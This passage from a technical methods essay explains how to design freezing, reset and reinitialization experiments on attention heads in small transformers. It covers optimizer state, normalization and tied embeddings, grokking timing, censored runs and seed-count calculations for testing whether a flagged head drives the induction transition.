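Software settings can cause the same problem unnoticed. According to PyTorch's *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*, optimizers take a step when a weight's gradient is zero but skip the weight when its gradient is missing. Clearing the gradients now removes them by default, whereas PyTorch's older *AdamW* page lists setting them to zero as the default. The same script could therefore freeze a layer in one version and let it drift in another. In a demonstration in the forum thread *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?*, Adam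 with a learning rate of 1 moved a supposedly frozen weight from −2.61 to −3.19 on a zero gradient, but left it unchanged once the gradient was missing. The thread ends with the advice to give the optimizer only the weights that should be trained.

That advice works for whole layers but not for single heads, because most software stores the query weights of all heads in one matrix and updates or skips the whole matrix. A safer way to freeze a single head is to save its weights and copy them back after each optimizer step. Comparing the head's weights with the saved copy at the end of the window shows whether they changed.

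Other parameters can change what a frozen head computes. Many normalization layers multiply each coordinate of their input by a learned scale $\gamma$, so if $\hat x$ is the normalized vector, the head's queries are

$$\hat x\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W_Q .$$

Training the normalization's scale $\gamma$ has the same effect as rescaling the rows of the frozen matrix $W_Q$, so an experimenter who freezes a whole layer should freeze its normalization too. The eight heads of a layer share one normalization, so the simplest solution when freezing a single head is to train the network without learned scales. Batch normalization, common in image networks, also keeps running averages that change even though the optimizer doesn't update them. Li held these fixed.

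Tied embeddings can mislead in a similar way. Networks with tied embeddings, including those that Billa (2026) describes in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, use one matrix as both the token embedding and the output layer. Freezing or resetting the embeddings therefore does the same to the output layer, and the curvature of the shared matrix reflects both roles. If a statistic points to the embeddings, the test should use a network with separate matrices.

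### Releasing, resetting and reinitializing

The optimizer's averages also affect what happens when a freeze ends. PyTorch lets an experimenter add frozen layers to the optimizer once they should learn, but their averages then start from nothing. Adam's corrections for this make the first step, apart from the tiny constant $\epsilon$,

$$\eta\,\frac{\hat m_1}{\sqrt{\hat v_1}}=\eta\,\frac{g}{|g|}=\pm\eta ,$$

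so every weight moves by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. Keeping the averages from before the freeze can be worse if the gradients have since grown, because outdated averages allow oversized steps, as they did in the patch projections of vision transformers. Copying the weights back after each step avoids both problems, since the optimizer goes on updating its averages during the freeze.

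For a reset, the optimizer's averages should come from the same checkpoint as the weights. A reinitialized head has no matching averages, so the experimenter has to clear them and should raise the head's learning rate gradually. The control head needs the same treatment, because Şahin and colleagues found that clearing the averages could derail training. If the learning rate falls during the run, a released or reset head relearns at a lower learning rate than it would have had originally. The result of the pause is then no longer exactly $T_0+K$, so the experimenter has to run the pause to measure it.

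A formula for grokking shows how much the scale of new random weights can affect the timing. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, found that the delay between memorization and generalization under AdamW roughly follows

$$T_{\text{grok}}-T_{\text{mem}}\approx\frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star},$$

where $V_{\text{mem}}$ is the sum of all squared weights at memorization, $V_\star$ is the value at which the network generalizes, and $\kappa$ is about 0.24 for their one-layer transformers. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0, the factor in front is about 2,100 steps. If reinitializing a layer lowered the sum of squares by 30%, the formula would predict grokking about 740 steps sooner. They fitted it to undisturbed training, so this is only a rough guide. Shuffling the existing weights within each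 matrix avoids the problem, because it destroys what the layer has learned but leaves the sum of squares unchanged.

Freezing a layer also stops weight decay from shrinking its weights. When Truong and colleagues held the sum of squared weights constant after memorization or removed weight decay, none of six networks generalized, while all three unmodified networks did. In a grokking experiment, freezing a large layer could therefore delay the transition just by keeping this sum high. The control layer should match the flagged layer in both its sum of squared weights and its number of weights.

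### Dating the transition

An accuracy threshold that works for one task may not work for another. Billa counted a task as learned when accuracy reached 50%, but the induction network is already that accurate during its plateau. For this network, the transition time could be the first evaluation with at least 75% accuracy on unseen characters, if accuracy stays at or above 75% for the next five evaluations. Evaluations should be evenly spaced throughout the run.

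The choice of measure can matter more than the intervention. In Billa's networks, the log-probability of the right answer passed the midpoint of its range 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50%. The name of the transition can also be ambiguous. In OLMo 1B, "the induction phase transition" could mean the growth of the induction circuit, which Xu found reached its final size after about 20 billion tokens, or the shift of attention toward the first token of the text, which was only half complete at 264 billion.

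Some frozen runs may never cross the threshold. Statisticians call these runs censored, because they show only that the transition didn't happen before the run ended. In Billa's experiments, this happened in two of 144 combinations of task, difficulty and network size. Neither the smallest nor the largest network reached 50% on the hardest multiplication problems. But Billa stopped the largest at step 18,000, and four networks of intermediate size needed 43,000 to 56,000 steps, so only the smallest network's failure is much evidence that a network couldn't learn the task.

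Leaving out censored runs would hide the strongest effect a freeze can have. Suppose eight frozen runs have a limit of 50,000 steps. Six make the transition, after 9,000, 10,000, 11,000, 12,000, 14,000 and 16,000 steps, and two reach the limit without making it. The mean of the six is 12,000 steps, but the median of all eight is 13,000. Li's summary, the restricted mean, counts each censored run as 50,000 steps and gives 21,500. Restricted means can be compared fairly as long as every branch has the same limit.

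If some runs stop early, for example because of a crash, the Kaplan–Meier estimate uses them for as long as they lasted. It gives the share of runs still without a transition at time $t$ as

$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ runs make the transition at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ were still running without one just before. *Too much information* (2022) applies this estimate to programs that solve logical formulas under a time limit. The log-rank test, which *Computational Pathology* (2016) describes for groups of patients, compares two such curves. In its basic form, it ignores the fact that branches come in pairs from the same seed.

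To detect relocation, the experimenter should repeat the measurements of all heads in every branch, the same number of steps after that branch's own transition (say 2,000), and compare the results with those from the untouched run. The measurements should include each head's curvature ratio and induction strength, the accuracy with only that head switched off, and the accuracy with only that head left on in its layer.

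### How many seeds

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of transition times between seeds, and $\Delta$ the smallest shift worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, two independent groups each need about

$$n = 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs. Take a hypothetical average transition time of 10,000 steps and a standard deviation of 2,000. This is the same relative spread, about 20%, that Truong and colleagues report for grokking. Detecting a shift of 2,000 steps then takes 16 runs per group, and detecting 1,000 steps takes 63.

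Branches from the same checkpoint need fewer seeds because a slow seed tends to be slow in both. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two branches' transition times, the requirement falls to about $15.7\,(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ seeds. Small samples need slightly more, because the experimenter also has to estimate the spread from them:

| Comparison, for a shift of one standard deviation | Formula | With small-sample correction |
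|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 16 per group | 17 per group |
| Paired branches, correlation 0.5 | 8 seeds | 10 seeds |
| Paired branches, correlation 0.8 | 4 seeds | 6 seeds |

A few pilot seeds give only poor estimates of the spread and the correlation, so it would be sensible to plan for 16 pairs anyway. If the experimenter treats all three windows as equally important, testing each at a stricter significance level raises the number of independent runs needed from 16 to 21 per group.

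These formulas assume that every run makes the transition. When some don't, a simple alternative is to count the seeds in which the transition came later with the flagged head frozen than with the control frozen. A censored run, which ends before any transition, counts as later than any run that makes the transition. If freezing the flagged head had the same effect as freezing the control, a split of 13 to 3 or more extreme, in either direction, would occur about 2% of the time.

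Each seed needs ten runs: two untouched, six with a temporary freeze and two with a freeze that is never released. At seven minutes per run, sixteen seeds would take about 19 hours, plus time for measurements and longer runs. Computing power is therefore no obstacle at this scale. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* reports training several thousand seeds of a small transformer within a few hours on eight GPUs.

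### Deciding in advance what each result would mean

The experimenter should first check that freezing a head can block induction. Dong and colleagues found that other weights can learn to work around random query and key weights, and they might also work around a fully frozen head. To check this, the experimenter can switch off seven of the eight second-layer heads and freeze the remaining one from the start. If the transition still happens, freezing is too weak a test, and the main experiment should switch heads off instead.

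Suppose the check succeeds, and the experimenter has chosen 2,000 steps as the smallest difference that matters and 50,000 as the limit. The unreleased freezes then decide the main question, whether the transition depends on learning in the flagged head:

| Result over 16 seeds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| In at least 13 seeds, the transition fails with the flagged head frozen but happens with the control head frozen | Confirms the claim for this network and this length of run |
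| The transition usually happens with the flagged head frozen, but at least 2,000 steps later than with the control frozen, and other heads do the work | Weakens the claim: the head affects the timing, but the transition can happen without it |
| The transition happens in both branches, and the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within 2,000 steps either way | Refutes the claim that this head matters more than others |
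| The transition fails in both branches | Leaves the claim untested, since freezing any head prevents the transition |
| The confidence interval includes both zero and differences above 2,000 steps | Undecided: the experiment needs more seeds |

The second result is the most likely, because every second-layer head in Singh's network could learn induction alone. The statistic would still be correct for the untouched run if ablations in that run show that the flagged head contributes most.

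The temporary freezes help show when the head learns. A freeze of $K$ steps can delay the transition by $K$ steps through lost training time alone, so only a longer delay needs another explanation. If freezing the head before the transition causes a longer delay than freezing it across the transition, the head did its important learning before the loss dropped. In that case, a statistic that peaks during the drop would identify the right head but date its learning too late.
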